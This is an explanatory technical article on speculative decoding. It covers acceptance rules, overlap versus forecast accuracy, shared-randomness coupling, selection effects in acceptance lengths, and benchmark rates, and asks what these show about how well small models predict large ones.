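# What draft-model acceptance rates in speculative decoding show about small models predicting large ones

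## What is speculative decoding, and why might it show how well small models predict large ones?

Speculative decoding makes a large language model produce text faster. A small model, called the draft model, guesses the next few pieces of the text. The large model, called the target model, then checks all the guesses together, keeps those that pass and replaces the first one that fails. The acceptance rate is the probability that a guess passes the check, given that all earlier guesses in the same round passed. Because it measures how often the small model anticipated the large one, it seems relevant to the more general question of how well a small model can predict what a larger one will do.

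### How a language model produces text

Language models work with tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. *Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) gives the example of "One small step for man, one giant leap for mankind", which a common tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) divides into 12 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The most well known movie director is", a model might give "Steven" 70% and "Quentin" 30%. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Generating the 12-token sentence therefore takes 12 runs.

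A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw follows the model's probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the 70/30 split between the two directors becomes roughly 84/16, while temperatures above 1 make the split more even. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token. Always taking that token is called greedy decoding. It involves no chance, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

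Producing tokens one by one is slow mainly because the chip has to read all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory for each token. For a large model, this can mean reading about a terabyte of data per word. Leviathan and colleagues explain that modern chips perform hundreds of trillions of operations per second but read only trillions of bytes per second, so they could do hundreds of operations for each byte they read. Text generation needs only a few, so most of the arithmetic capacity is unused. The model cannot start on the next token early, because each token depends on the ones before it. In *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) measured 14.1 milliseconds per token for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights), running on 16 of Google's TPU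 chips.

Speculative decoding uses the idle capacity. A model of this kind must generate tokens one at a time, but if another source supplies a candidate continuation, the model can score all its positions in parallel. Chen and colleagues observe that scoring a short continuation takes about as long as generating one token.

### One round of drafting and checking

vLLM (2026), in *Exploring Speculative Decoding in vLLM on AMD GPUs*, works through a small case. The text so far is "The weather today is", and the draft model proposes four tokens: "sunny", "and", "warm", "outside". One pass of the target gives its own distribution at each of the four positions, and also at the position after the last. The check then runs from left to right. "Sunny" and "and" pass. In third place the target selects "clear", so "warm" fails and "clear" takes its place. The software also throws away "outside", however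 sensible it may be, because the draft model chose it on the assumption that "warm" would precede it. The next round starts from "The weather today is sunny and clear".

That round produced three tokens from one run of the target. If all four proposals had been accepted, the run would have produced five. If the first had been rejected, it would still have produced one, so speculative decoding never needs more target runs than ordinary decoding.

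Whether a proposed token passes depends on how the target decodes. Under greedy decoding, it passes if it is the target's own most likely token. Under random sampling, requiring both models to draw the same token would reject good guesses. Leviathan and colleagues give the example of two identical models that each draw a number from 1 to 100 with equal probability. Their draws would match only once in a hundred times, even though each model predicts the other's probabilities perfectly. The check for sampled text therefore accepts a proposed token with a chance that depends on the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to it. Under this rule, the acceptance rate measures how much the two distributions overlap. If the token fails, the software draws a replacement from a corrected version of the target's distribution, so the final text has exactly the distribution that the target alone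 would have produced, however poor the draft model is.

In practice, rounding errors make this guarantee slightly inexact. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that the length of greedy outputs changed with the number of requests the hardware handled at once, with or without a draft model. They attributed this to the chips' arithmetic.

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2023), which gave the method its present form, includes an example in which a draft model of 6 million parameters helps a target of 97 million generate a 38-token sentence. The target ran only 9 times, and the first run yielded 5 tokens. Each run adds one token of the target's own, so about 29 of the 38 must have come from the draft model, which is one-sixteenth the target's size. This share is not an acceptance rate, because it leaves out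 rejected proposals, and one sentence chosen as an illustration is weak evidence about the average.

A small model can get this far because some tokens are much easier to predict than others. Suppose a text asks for the square root of 7, and the reply restates the question before giving the value, 2.646. The model can copy the "7" from the question, but it has to calculate or remember "2.646". Leviathan and colleagues suggest that large models' advantage comes from the difficult tokens, and that small models approximate large ones reasonably well on the many easy ones. The easy tokens make speculative decoding faster, but they also mean that a high acceptance rate could consist largely of successes on tokens that hardly needed a large model.

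### Origins and present use

Speculative decoding is named after speculative execution, in which a computer processor begins a task before it is clear whether the result will be needed. Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit (2018) brought the idea to text generation in *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models*. They added output layers to a translation model to predict several tokens at once, used the original model to check the predictions in parallel, and kept the longest run that matched what greedy decoding would have produced. This halved the number of decoding steps with no loss of quality, but it worked only for greedy decoding and required additional training. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference*, a survey by Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), credits a later system, SpecDec, with the first use of an independent draft model.

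In a paper that first appeared in 2022, Leviathan and colleagues at Google extended the method to random sampling and showed that existing small models could serve as drafts without retraining. They reported that T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, ran two to three times faster. Chen and colleagues at DeepMind independently arrived at the same core idea and reported speedups of 2 to 2.5 times on Chinchilla.

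By 2026 speculative decoding has become routine in serving large models. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding*, a documentation page for a widely deployed open-source serving engine, lists drafting methods ranging from separate draft models to lookup of repeated phrases, and NVIDIA's *Speculative Decoding* lists a similar range for the company's own software. SGLang, another serving engine, runs it on Google's cloud platform Vertex AI, according to LMSYS's *From research to production* (2025). Google also uses it to speed up AI Overviews in Search, and Matias's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) attributes the speed of the Gemini 3.5 Flash model to techniques that build on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses it for live traffic to its V4 models. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's newest draft design delivers text to V4-Flash users 60% to 85% faster than the previous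 one did, at equal total throughput. Many of these newer draft designs use the target model's internal activations as well as the text, an advantage that an outside predictor would not have.

### Running a model or consulting a surrogate

You can predict what a language model will write by running it on the same input. With greedy decoding, one run gives the answer, apart from rounding effects. With random sampling, one run gives only one possible output, but enough runs can estimate the distribution to any desired precision. Either way, the prediction takes at least as much compute as the behaviour it predicts. The alternative is to use a surrogate, meaning any model that stands in for the original and takes less compute to run. A surrogate can be wrong, and its value depends on how often it is wrong and about what.

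Speculative decoding combines the two routes. In every round, the draft model acts as a surrogate for the target model, and a pass through the target checks the draft's predictions. Liu and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which a method that predicted the large model perfectly would remove any need to run it. Actual drafts fall well short of that, and each round records which predictions were accepted and which were rejected. Serving systems constantly generate these comparisons as a by-product, and researchers have published acceptance rates for many pairs of models and many kinds of text. These rates are thus very probably the largest body of measurements on how well surrogates track large language models. Leviathan and colleagues, who invented the technique, call the average acceptance rate "a natural measure of how well" the small model approximates the large one.

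It is unclear whether acceptance rates also indicate how well a small model can predict a large model's answers, actions or choices, which are what people usually want to predict. A draft model predicts only a few tokens before the target model corrects the text, while a model forecasting a whole decision gets no corrections along the way.

Predicting agents matters to decision theory, the study of rational choice, because an agent's payoff sometimes depends on what a predictor expected it to do. In such cases, the best known of which is Newcomb's problem, rival theories recommend different acts. How well these cases describe real situations depends partly on whether a predictor much simpler than the agent could be accurate enough.

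### Measurements made to save time

Acceptance rates call for some caution because the people who gathered them wanted faster text, and the draft model that predicts best does not always give the fastest system. When Leviathan and colleagues sped up greedy English-to-German translation by T5-XXL, a draft model of 800 million parameters reached an acceptance rate of 0.82 and made the system 1.7 times faster. A draft model of 77 million parameters reached only 0.75 but made it 3.4 times faster, because each guess took much less time to compute. Even a poor predictor can be useful. On the same task, a bigram model, which is a lookup table that guesses each token from the one before, had an acceptance rate of about 0.2 and still gave a speedup of 1.25 times.

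Such considerations determine which predictors researchers measure. Chen and colleagues rejected a 7-billion-parameter draft model for Chinchilla because it needed 5 milliseconds per token even on its best hardware arrangement. They instead trained a wide, shallow 4-billion-parameter model that needed 1.8 milliseconds, and their published results are for that model. Cheng and colleagues explain that DeepSeek long limited its production drafts to one token because longer drafts reduced total throughput under heavy traffic. Acceptance rates from that setup could only measure how well the draft model predicted the next token.

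Speedups are an even worse guide, because they also depend on how long the draft model takes to run and how busy the server is. In tests by Liu and colleagues on grade-school mathematics problems, a draft for an 8-billion-parameter target had a higher acceptance rate (81%) than a draft for a 70-billion-parameter target (75%), but produced a much smaller speedup. Liu and colleagues estimate that one pass of the draft took 37.5% as long as a pass of the target in the first pair and about 12.5% as long in the second. *Cadence* (Kozyrakis, 2026) describes a moment when a server was handling 112 requests at once. SGLang's default form of speculative decoding raised total output by 13%, but 26% of the requests ran slower than they would have without it. Those requests had too few accepted tokens to make up for the extra work, though the same drafts might have saved time on an idle machine.

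Some software loosens the acceptance check to gain speed. NVIDIA, for example, offers a relaxed mode for the passages in which a DeepSeek model reasons before answering. In this mode, a proposed token can pass if it is among the target model's top candidates, so the acceptance rate overstates how often the draft model predicted the target's top-ranked token.

None of this distorts the acceptance rate where the check is strict. Leviathan and colleagues treat the rate as a property of the two models and the task, and account for hardware in a separate term. But the need for speed skews the sample towards small, shallow drafts. A forecaster with no deadline could use a larger surrogate. The T5 figures give a first idea of the benefit, since increasing the draft's parameters tenfold raised the acceptance rate by seven percentage points.

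## What does an acceptance rate measure?

The meaning of an acceptance rate depends on the rule for accepting tokens. Under greedy decoding, it is the share of the draft model's guesses that were right. Under sampling, it is the overlap between the draft and target models' probability distributions, which can be well above or below the share of tokens the draft model could have predicted.

### The acceptance rule

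At a given position, let p(x) be the probability that the target gives to token x, and q(x) the probability that the draft gives to it, both after any temperature setting. The draft model draws a token x from q. Under the rule of Leviathan and colleagues, the software accepts x with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

A token therefore always passes if the target gives it at least as much probability as the draft does. If the draft gave it three times the target's probability, it passes one time in three. After a rejection, the software subtracts the draft's probability q(x) from the target's probability p(x) for every token, sets negative results to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and draws a replacement from the resulting distribution.

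Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with target probabilities p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and draft probabilities q = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). A and B are always accepted when drafted, while C is accepted one time in three, so a rejection happens with probability 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. The differences p − q are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, so the replacement is A or B with equal chance. The output is therefore A with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, B with probability 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and C with probability 0.1, which matches the target probabilities.

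The general proof takes the same steps. A token x can reach the output in two ways:

- The draft proposes it and it passes. This has probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)). Summed over all tokens, this gives the total probability of acceptance, α = Σ min(p(x), q(x)).
- The draft's proposal fails and x is the replacement. A failure has probability 1 − α. The replacement is x with probability (p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)))/(1 − α), because the leftover amounts sum to exactly 1 − α. The product is p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)).

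The two probabilities add up to p(x), whatever q is.

The proof also yields a formula for the acceptance rate. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, so min(p, q) = (p + q − |p − q|)/2. Summing over all tokens gives

α = Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)| = 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no token. In the example TV is 0.2 and α is 0.8. Every position in a text has its own p and q and hence its own overlap, and a published acceptance rate is an average over many positions.

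### Overlap is not forecast accuracy

In the example, α is 0.8, which is higher than the accuracy anyone could achieve by forecasting a token that the target then draws independently of the forecast. The best forecast is A, which is right with probability 0.6, and even a perfect copy of the target's probabilities would not improve on it without knowledge of the random draw. α is higher because the software draws the guess first and keeps it as often as the target's probabilities allow, which makes the output more likely to match the guess. If the two models drew their tokens independently, they would match with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.39.

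A coupling is a procedure that draws jointly from two distributions. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) explain in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* that no coupling can make the two draws agree more often than 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions, and that the acceptance rule reaches this maximum. The rule can do so only because the checking step has access to the draft model's guess and probabilities.

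The table compares four pairs of distributions. "Top guess" is the probability that a sampling target draws the draft's most likely token.

| Target p | Draft q | α | Top guess | Independent draws match | Same most likely token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.39 | yes |
| ten tokens at 0.1 each | the same | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | tie |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | yes |
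| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.50 | no |

In the second row, the draft's distribution matches the target's exactly, so every guess is accepted, but a forecast of the target's sampled token would still be wrong nine times out of ten. In the third row, the draft and target have the same most likely token, but the draft gives it too little probability, so α is lower than the accuracy of the draft's top guess. An acceptance rate under sampling is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on forecast accuracy.

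Daliri and colleagues show a draft model steering the output of a real language model. They asked Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model whether NP-hard problems (a class of computing problems with no known fast exact solution) can be approximated efficiently. Using the same random seed each time, they ran it alone, with a 9-billion-parameter draft model, and with a 2-billion-parameter one. Under the standard acceptance rule, the three runs gave three different answers. All three were legitimate samples from the same distribution, but which one appeared depended on the draft model, so there was no settled answer for the draft to predict.

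Under sampling, α measures how closely the draft's probabilities match the target's. Total variation distance is also the largest error that q can make about the probability of any set of tokens. In the first row, the draft's largest error is 0.2, because it gives C a probability of 0.3 and the target gives it 0.1. A high α means that the draft can reliably estimate how often the target would produce a given token over many runs from the same text, but it doesn't mean that the draft can reliably predict which token the target would produce on the next run.

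The choice of rule also affects comparisons between published results. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) examined the code behind several recent draft designs and found three rules in use when the target model samples its tokens. DFlash and DeepSeek's DSpark use the standard rule. DFlare proposes the draft's single most likely token and accepts it with the probability the target gives it. One version of Domino's code draws a token from each model independently and keeps the draft's token only if the two match. For the first pair in the table, these rules would give acceptance rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.39, respectively.

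The gap between the first two rules appears to be smaller on real text than in the example. Zhou and colleagues trained six draft designs for Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. They ran each design with the draft sampling its guesses and again with the draft always proposing its top token, while the target sampled both times. At the first position of a round, where both versions start from the same kind of text, sampling the guesses raised acceptance by 5.6 to 7.1 percentage points. For these pairs, the overlap is therefore about six points higher than the accuracy of the draft's best guess. The gap is probably small because the target usually put most of its probability on one token. Zhou and colleagues measured the target's entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, and found averages between 0.07 and 0.53 nats across ten benchmarks, compared with 0.69 nats for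 an even choice between two tokens.

### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding removes the gap. Leviathan and colleagues treat it as a special case of sampling in which p and q each put all their probability on a single token. The overlap at each position is then 1 if the two models rank the same token first and 0 otherwise. Its average, α, is the share of positions at which they agree, or the greedy agreement. Because the target's token is fixed before the draft model predicts it, the acceptance rate is the draft model's accuracy in the ordinary sense.

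Greedy agreement ignores how close the top tokens are in probability. In the last row of the table, the two distributions are almost the same, with an α of 0.98 under sampling, but greedy decoding would record a miss every time. In the third row, it would record a match every time, even though the draft gives the target's top token much less probability than the target does. The two rates can differ noticeably for the same pair of models. For the 77-million-parameter T5 draft on translation, the rate is 0.75 under greedy decoding and 0.62 when both models sample at a temperature of 1.

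A draft model that always proposes its top token to a target model that samples falls between these cases. The proposed token x is accepted with probability p(x), the target's probability for x. This is equivalent to sampling a token from the target independently and checking whether it matches the proposal. The acceptance rate therefore measures how often the draft correctly predicts the target's token, but the randomness of the target's sampling limits even a perfect draft.

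*REAL Loss* (Tian, 2026) compared two ways of choosing guesses from a draft model trained to do well under sampling. The target was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at a temperature of 1. Each check by the target yielded an average of 4.79 tokens when the draft sampled its guesses and 4.54 when it proposed its top token. Readers therefore need to know the temperatures of both models to interpret an acceptance figure as a forecast score.

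### Predicting with the same random numbers

A sampled token depends on the target's probabilities and on the random numbers used to draw from them. A forecaster who knew both could do better than 0.6 in the three-token example. Daliri and colleagues studied how much better a draft can do when it and the target share the random numbers but exchange nothing else.

Their preferred method is Gumbel sampling, which many language-model programs already use. For every token i in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1, which both models use. The target picks the token with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ, and the draft picks the one with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/qᵢ. Each model's picks still follow its own distribution exactly. But a uᵢ close to 1 makes both models more likely to pick token i, so their picks tend to coincide.

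Suppose the shared numbers for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7. The target's values are then 1.16, 0.35 and 3.57, and the draft's are 1.39, 0.53 and 1.19. B has the lowest value for both models, so both pick it. If the shared numbers are instead 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, the target's values are 0.85, 4.01 and 2.23, so it picks A. The draft's values are 1.02, 6.02 and 0.74, so it picks C, which has a higher probability under the draft than under the target.

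Daliri and colleagues derive the exact probability of a match. For each token j that both models can produce, the probability that both pick it is one divided by the sum, over all tokens i, of the larger of pᵢ/pⱼ and qᵢ/qⱼ. In the example the sums are 2.1, 5 and 10, so the models agree with probability 1/2.1 + 1/5 + 1/10, or about 0.776. This is close to the acceptance rule's 0.8, although the target now draws its token without using the guess. For the two identical distributions over ten tokens, the probability of a match rises from 0.1 to 1.

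Whatever the distributions, the probability of a match under Gumbel sampling is at least

(1 − TV)/(1 + TV),

which is 0.67 for a TV of 0.2. No method that relies on shared random numbers alone can guarantee more. Daliri and colleagues give a short proof for one case. Take three models over the tokens A, B and C, one split evenly between A and B, one between A and C, and one between B and C. Any two of them have a TV of 1/2. The three can never all produce the same token, because each token is impossible for one of them. At most one of the three possible pairs can therefore match on any run, and so at least one pair matches no more than a third of the time. This equals (1 − 1/2)/(1 + 1/2), whereas the standard acceptance rule would reach 1/2.

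Language models usually do better than this worst case. Daliri and colleagues compared the next-token distributions of Gemma 27B and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma at 32 positions in each of several answers, drawing 20,000 times at each position. The match rate was often close to 1 − TV. When they used the method for speculative decoding, Gemma 27B gave the same answer to the question about NP-hard problems with either draft model as it did without one. With shared random numbers, the target's token does not depend on the draft model's guess, so the acceptance rate again measures how accurately the draft model forecasts that token. However, the draft model needs the target's random numbers to make the forecast.

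### DICE: using the draws to choose what to draft

*Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (Zeng and Zanette, November 2026) presents DICE, a method that uses this advantage to speed up decoding. DICE fixes the random numbers before drafting begins. A formula computes them from the request's seed and the position in the text, so the programs running the draft and target models can each reproduce them without exchanging data. The draft model then uses them to choose which continuations to prepare.

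DICE applies this to draft trees, which contain several alternative continuations of the same text for the target to check in one pass. It adds the known Gumbel numbers to the draft model's scores and uses the available branches for the continuations with the highest combined scores. The target picks tokens using its own probabilities and the same Gumbel numbers, so the tree affects how many tokens each pass yields but not which tokens they are.

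Zeng and Zanette tested 18 combinations of target model, draft model and serving software at a temperature of 1, handling one request at a time. Using the random numbers raised throughput in every combination, by 4.3% to 24.6% over the same draft model without them. Throughput did not improve at temperature 0, as expected, because decoding there involves no randomness.

Zeng and Zanette tested whether the added noise itself helped by making the trees more varied. They gave the draft random numbers unrelated to those the target would use, and the number of tokens gained per pass fell by 11% to 14% compared with a draft that received none. With the correct numbers, it rose by 11% to 24%. Adding a trained neural network to improve the estimate of the target's choice contributed at most 1.5 percentage points more. In these tests, knowing the target's random numbers helped much more than having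 a somewhat better model of the target.

DICE also speeds up a technique from *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (Kumar, Dao and May, 2026), in which the draft model runs on its own chip and prepares the next round while the target is still checking the current one. To do this, the draft model must predict how many of its guesses will pass and which token the target will supply after them.

The standard acceptance rule accepts a guessed token x if p(x)/q(x), the target's probability for x divided by the draft's, is at least u, a random number between 0 and 1 that can be known in advance. If the draft gave its guess a probability of 0.5 and u is 0.1, the guess passes if the target gives it at least 0.05. If u is 0.9, the target must give it at least 0.45. Across four pairs of models, knowing u in advance raised the share of rounds for which the right draft was ready from 46–68% to 70–81%,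 and increased throughput by 4.0% to 13.7%.

In this second application, the draft model may use u to select what to prepare, but not to choose the guesses. The proof that the output keeps the target's distribution requires the guess and u to be independent. If the guess depended on u, then when u was small the draft model could propose tokens that the target rarely produces, and they would be accepted too often.

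These results separate two causes of failed predictions. When the target model samples, some of the draft model's misses occur because its estimates of the target's probabilities are wrong, and others only because it lacks the random numbers used to pick the token. An outside predictor would normally lack those numbers too, so modelling the target better would not prevent the second kind of miss.

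### Which guesses enter the average

The software discards everything after a failed guess, so every guess counted in an acceptance rate follows text that the target model has accepted. The rate therefore doesn't measure how the draft model's errors would build up over a long output.

Acceptance also changes which texts the later guesses start from. Accepted tokens have probabilities proportional to min(p, q), so, as Tian points out, they follow neither the target's distribution nor the draft's. In the three-token example, A, B and C make up 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 of accepted tokens. The second guess in a round therefore disproportionately follows tokens to which both models gave high probability.

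Rounds also last longer in easy passages, which raises the acceptance rate for later guesses. If half of all rounds fall in passages where each guess passes with probability 0.9, and half in passages where it passes with probability 0.5, the acceptance rate for first guesses is 0.70. Rounds in easy passages are more likely to survive, so they make up 64% of those that reach a second guess, and the rate there is 0.76. For third guesses it is 0.81. The increase comes entirely from hard cases dropping out, not from the draft predicting any better.

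Zhou and colleagues found direct evidence of this selection. They measured the target's entropy at each position in a round for three kinds of draft. It tended to be lower at the accepted positions than at the position where a rejection ended the round. The pattern appeared with both target models they tested, at 4 and 8 billion parameters. Tian found that, during training, when one guess overlapped well with the target, the next guess tended to as well. Multiplying the average rates for each position therefore underestimated how long runs of accepted tokens would be.

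Tian's measurements suggest that selection can hide a real decline. With the best-performing draft, 84.7% of rounds had at least one accepted guess, 70.6% had at least two, and 31.5% had all seven. At each position, the acceptance rate among rounds where all earlier guesses were accepted was between 0.83 and 0.86. The seventh guess should be harder than the first because the draft is predicting further ahead. The rate most likely stays flat because the later guesses that get counted tend to be in easier passages, which roughly offsets their greater difficulty.

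Some draft models have an additional disadvantage at later positions because they generate all the tokens in a round at once, so their choice of third token doesn't depend on which second token was sampled. Zhou and colleagues found that in these models, the acceptance rate for the next token was 38 to 43 percentage points lower when the previous accepted token was not the target model's most probable choice than when it was. The drop was only 8 to 9 points in draft models that condition each token on the ones they have already drafted. Low acceptance at later positions can therefore reflect the draft model's design as much as the target's predictability.

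Leviathan and colleagues avoided selection within rounds by having the target model generate 10,000 tokens for each setting and computing the overlap between the two models at every token, including positions that a real round would not have reached. Their average therefore describes how well the draft model matches the target over ordinary text, whereas rates for later positions in a running system describe only the rounds that reached those positions.

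### From acceptance rate to acceptance length

Many papers report an acceptance length instead of a rate. This is the average number of tokens gained per check by the target, including the one that the target supplies itself. If every guess passes with the same probability α, independently of the others, then the first k guesses all pass with probability αᵏ. With a draft length of γ tokens, the expected gain is 1 + α + α² + … + α^γ, which equals

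(1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α).

An acceptance rate of 0.8 with five guesses per round gives 3.69 tokens per check. Tokens per check can rise steeply as the acceptance rate approaches 1. With unlimited guesses, a rate of 0.8 would yield 5 tokens per check and a rate of 0.9 would yield 10, so a modest difference in prediction can look large when reported as tokens per check.

The formula assumes guesses are independent, but they aren't, because easy tokens cluster together. Leviathan and colleagues cite this assumption as one reason their predicted speedups did not exactly match the measured ones. The formula can still be accurate. For example, with Tian's first-position rate of 0.847 and seven guesses, it gives 4.8 tokens per check, and the measured value was 4.79.

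An acceptance length means little without the draft length. A value of 3.69 could come from five guesses at a rate of 0.8 or from three guesses at a rate of about 0.95. Some papers also leave out the target model's own token, which lowers the figure by one. The share of proposed tokens that end up in the text is different from the acceptance rate. With a rate of 0.8 and five guesses, that share is only 54%, because every rejection also discards the guesses after it.

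With draft trees, accepted length no longer follows directly from the acceptance rate. A single chain of guesses ends at the first mismatch, but a tree continues as long as any of its branches contains the target's token. In the three-token example, a tree with branches for A and B would contain the token the target draws 90% of the time. With ten equally likely tokens, a tree with ten branches would always contain the target's token, however well or poorly the draft predicts.

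Zhou and colleagues tested the same draft model with chains and with trees of guesses. The draft model was EAGLE-3, a small network that guesses tokens from the target's internal activations, and the target was Qwen3-8B with sampling. On the five benchmarks where the target's entropy was lowest, a chain of up to 15 guesses gained 4.82 tokens per check, while a tree seven levels deep, with a budget of 60 tokens to check, gained 6.19. Putting both results into the formula and ignoring the branching would imply an acceptance rate of about 0.80 for the chain and about 0.93 for the tree, even though the draft model was the same.

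The same caution applies to other figures based on several attempts. Kumar and colleagues report predicting the token that the target model itself supplies with up to 90% accuracy, but their system prepares for several candidate tokens at each position, and a prediction counts as correct if any of them is right. They found that the share of misses shrinks as a power of the number of candidates.

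## How often do large models accept a small model's tokens?

A large model that decodes greedily usually accepts 60% to 80% of the tokens that a much smaller model from the same family proposes. The rate tends to be high for code and low for roleplay. It rises slowly with the size of the small model and usually falls when the large model samples its tokens. Methods without a neural network also get some tokens right, so part of every acceptance rate comes from text that almost any predictor could continue.

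### The first measurements

Leviathan and colleagues published the earliest figures in 2022, for three target models. LaMDA was a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, T5-XXL translated English into German or summarized news articles, and the third model, with only 97 million parameters, generated text without a prompt. The unigram draft in the table uses only how common each token is, and the bigram draft uses only how often one token follows another.

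| Target and task | Draft | α, greedy | α, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 137B, dialogue | 100M | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| | 2B | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| | 8B | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| T5-XXL 11B, translation | unigram | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| | bigram | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| | 77M | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| | 250M | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| | 800M | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| T5-XXL 11B, summaries | unigram | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| | bigram | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| | 77M | 0.65 | 0.53 |
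| | 250M | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| | 800M | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 97M model, unprompted text | unigram | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| | bigram | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| | 6M | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Leviathan and colleagues concluded that drafts a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than the target tend to have acceptance rates between 0.5 and 0.9. The top of that range comes from a 6-million-parameter draft, which is only 16 times smaller than its 97-million-parameter target. That target is also weak by modern standards, so it had few abilities that the draft lacked. For the two larger targets, the neural drafts had acceptance rates between 0.53 and 0.82.

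### Rates by task in SPEED-Bench

*SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) compared drafting methods on a much wider range of text. Its 880 prompts, 80 in each of 11 categories, come from 18 public datasets. An earlier benchmark, SpecBench, had only ten prompts in most categories, and its multilingual prompts were all German-to-English translation tasks. To avoid such repetition, Abramovich and colleagues used a text-embedding model to measure how similar the candidate prompts were, then searched for the set with the least overall similarity. They work at NVIDIA, which made two of the draft models they tested. The target models are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025.

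In the main comparison, the draft proposed three tokens per round, so the acceptance length could range from 1 to 4. If every guess passes with the same probability α, the expected length is 1 + α + α² + α³. For Llama 3.3 70B with a 1-billion-parameter draft, the measured length on coding prompts was 2.72, which implies an α just under 0.75 (1 + 0.75 + 0.563 + 0.422 = 2.73). On roleplay prompts the length was 2.14, which implies an α of about 0.59 (1 + 0.59 + 0.348 + 0.205 = 2.14).

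The table gives acceptance lengths under greedy decoding, with the converted rates in brackets. DeepSeek R1's draft is an attached head, which has access to the target's internal activations. The last column covers a copying method that looks for an earlier occurrence of the latest few tokens and proposes the tokens that followed it.

| Category | Llama 3.3 70B, 1B draft | Qwen3 235B, 0.6B draft | DeepSeek R1, attached head | Llama 3.3 70B, copying |
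|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.72 (0.75) | 2.62 (0.72) | 2.76 (0.76) | 1.54 (0.36) |
| Multilingual | 2.59 (0.71) | 2.87 (0.78) | 2.68 (0.74) | 1.91 (0.51) |
| Answers from supplied documents | 2.50 (0.69) | 2.54 (0.70) | 2.61 (0.72) | 1.51 (0.35) |
| Summarization | 2.47 (0.68) | 2.37 (0.66) | 2.47 (0.68) | 1.36 (0.27) |
| Reasoning | 2.46 (0.68) | 2.51 (0.69) | 2.62 (0.72) | 1.34 (0.26) |
| Science and engineering | 2.45 (0.68) | 2.44 (0.68) | 2.62 (0.72) | 1.38 (0.28) |
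| Writing | 2.45 (0.68) | 2.19 (0.60) | 2.33 (0.65) | 1.33 (0.25) |
| Mathematics | 2.43 (0.67) | 2.69 (0.74) | 2.77 (0.76) | 1.43 (0.31) |
| Question answering | 2.35 (0.65) | 2.28 (0.63) | 2.52 (0.70) | 1.21 (0.17) |
| Humanities | 2.30 (0.64) | 2.32 (0.64) | 2.53 (0.70) | 1.39 (0.29) |
| Roleplay | 2.14 (0.59) | 1.92 (0.52) | 2.14 (0.59) | 1.15 (0.13) |
| Mean | 2.44 (0.68) | 2.43 (0.67) | 2.55 (0.70) | 1.41 (0.30) |

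Roleplay had the lowest acceptance length in seven of the eight combinations of target and neural draft that Abramovich and colleagues tested. The category with the highest acceptance length varied more. It was coding for Llama 3.3, multilingual prompts for Qwen3 235B and mathematics for DeepSeek R1.

Small differences between categories mean little, because they depend on which prompts the benchmark includes. Abramovich and colleagues drew ten random sets of prompts from the same sources and measured each with Llama 3.3 70B and an attached head. The acceptance length for roleplay varied by 22.7% of its average between sets, and only two of the ten sets produced the same ranking of categories. But two sets ordered only 5.6% of category pairs differently on average, so most of the reordering was among close neighbours. When the team instead selected prompts for diversity, the variation for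 roleplay fell to 0.6%. That makes the benchmark repeatable, but its prompts may not resemble what people ask.

The constant-rate assumption is least safe for copying, which tends to either succeed for many tokens in a row or fail on the first. An average length of 1.41 could come from a steady acceptance rate of 0.30, or from copying all three tokens correctly in 14% of rounds and none in the rest. In the second case, the large model would accept only 14% of first guesses.

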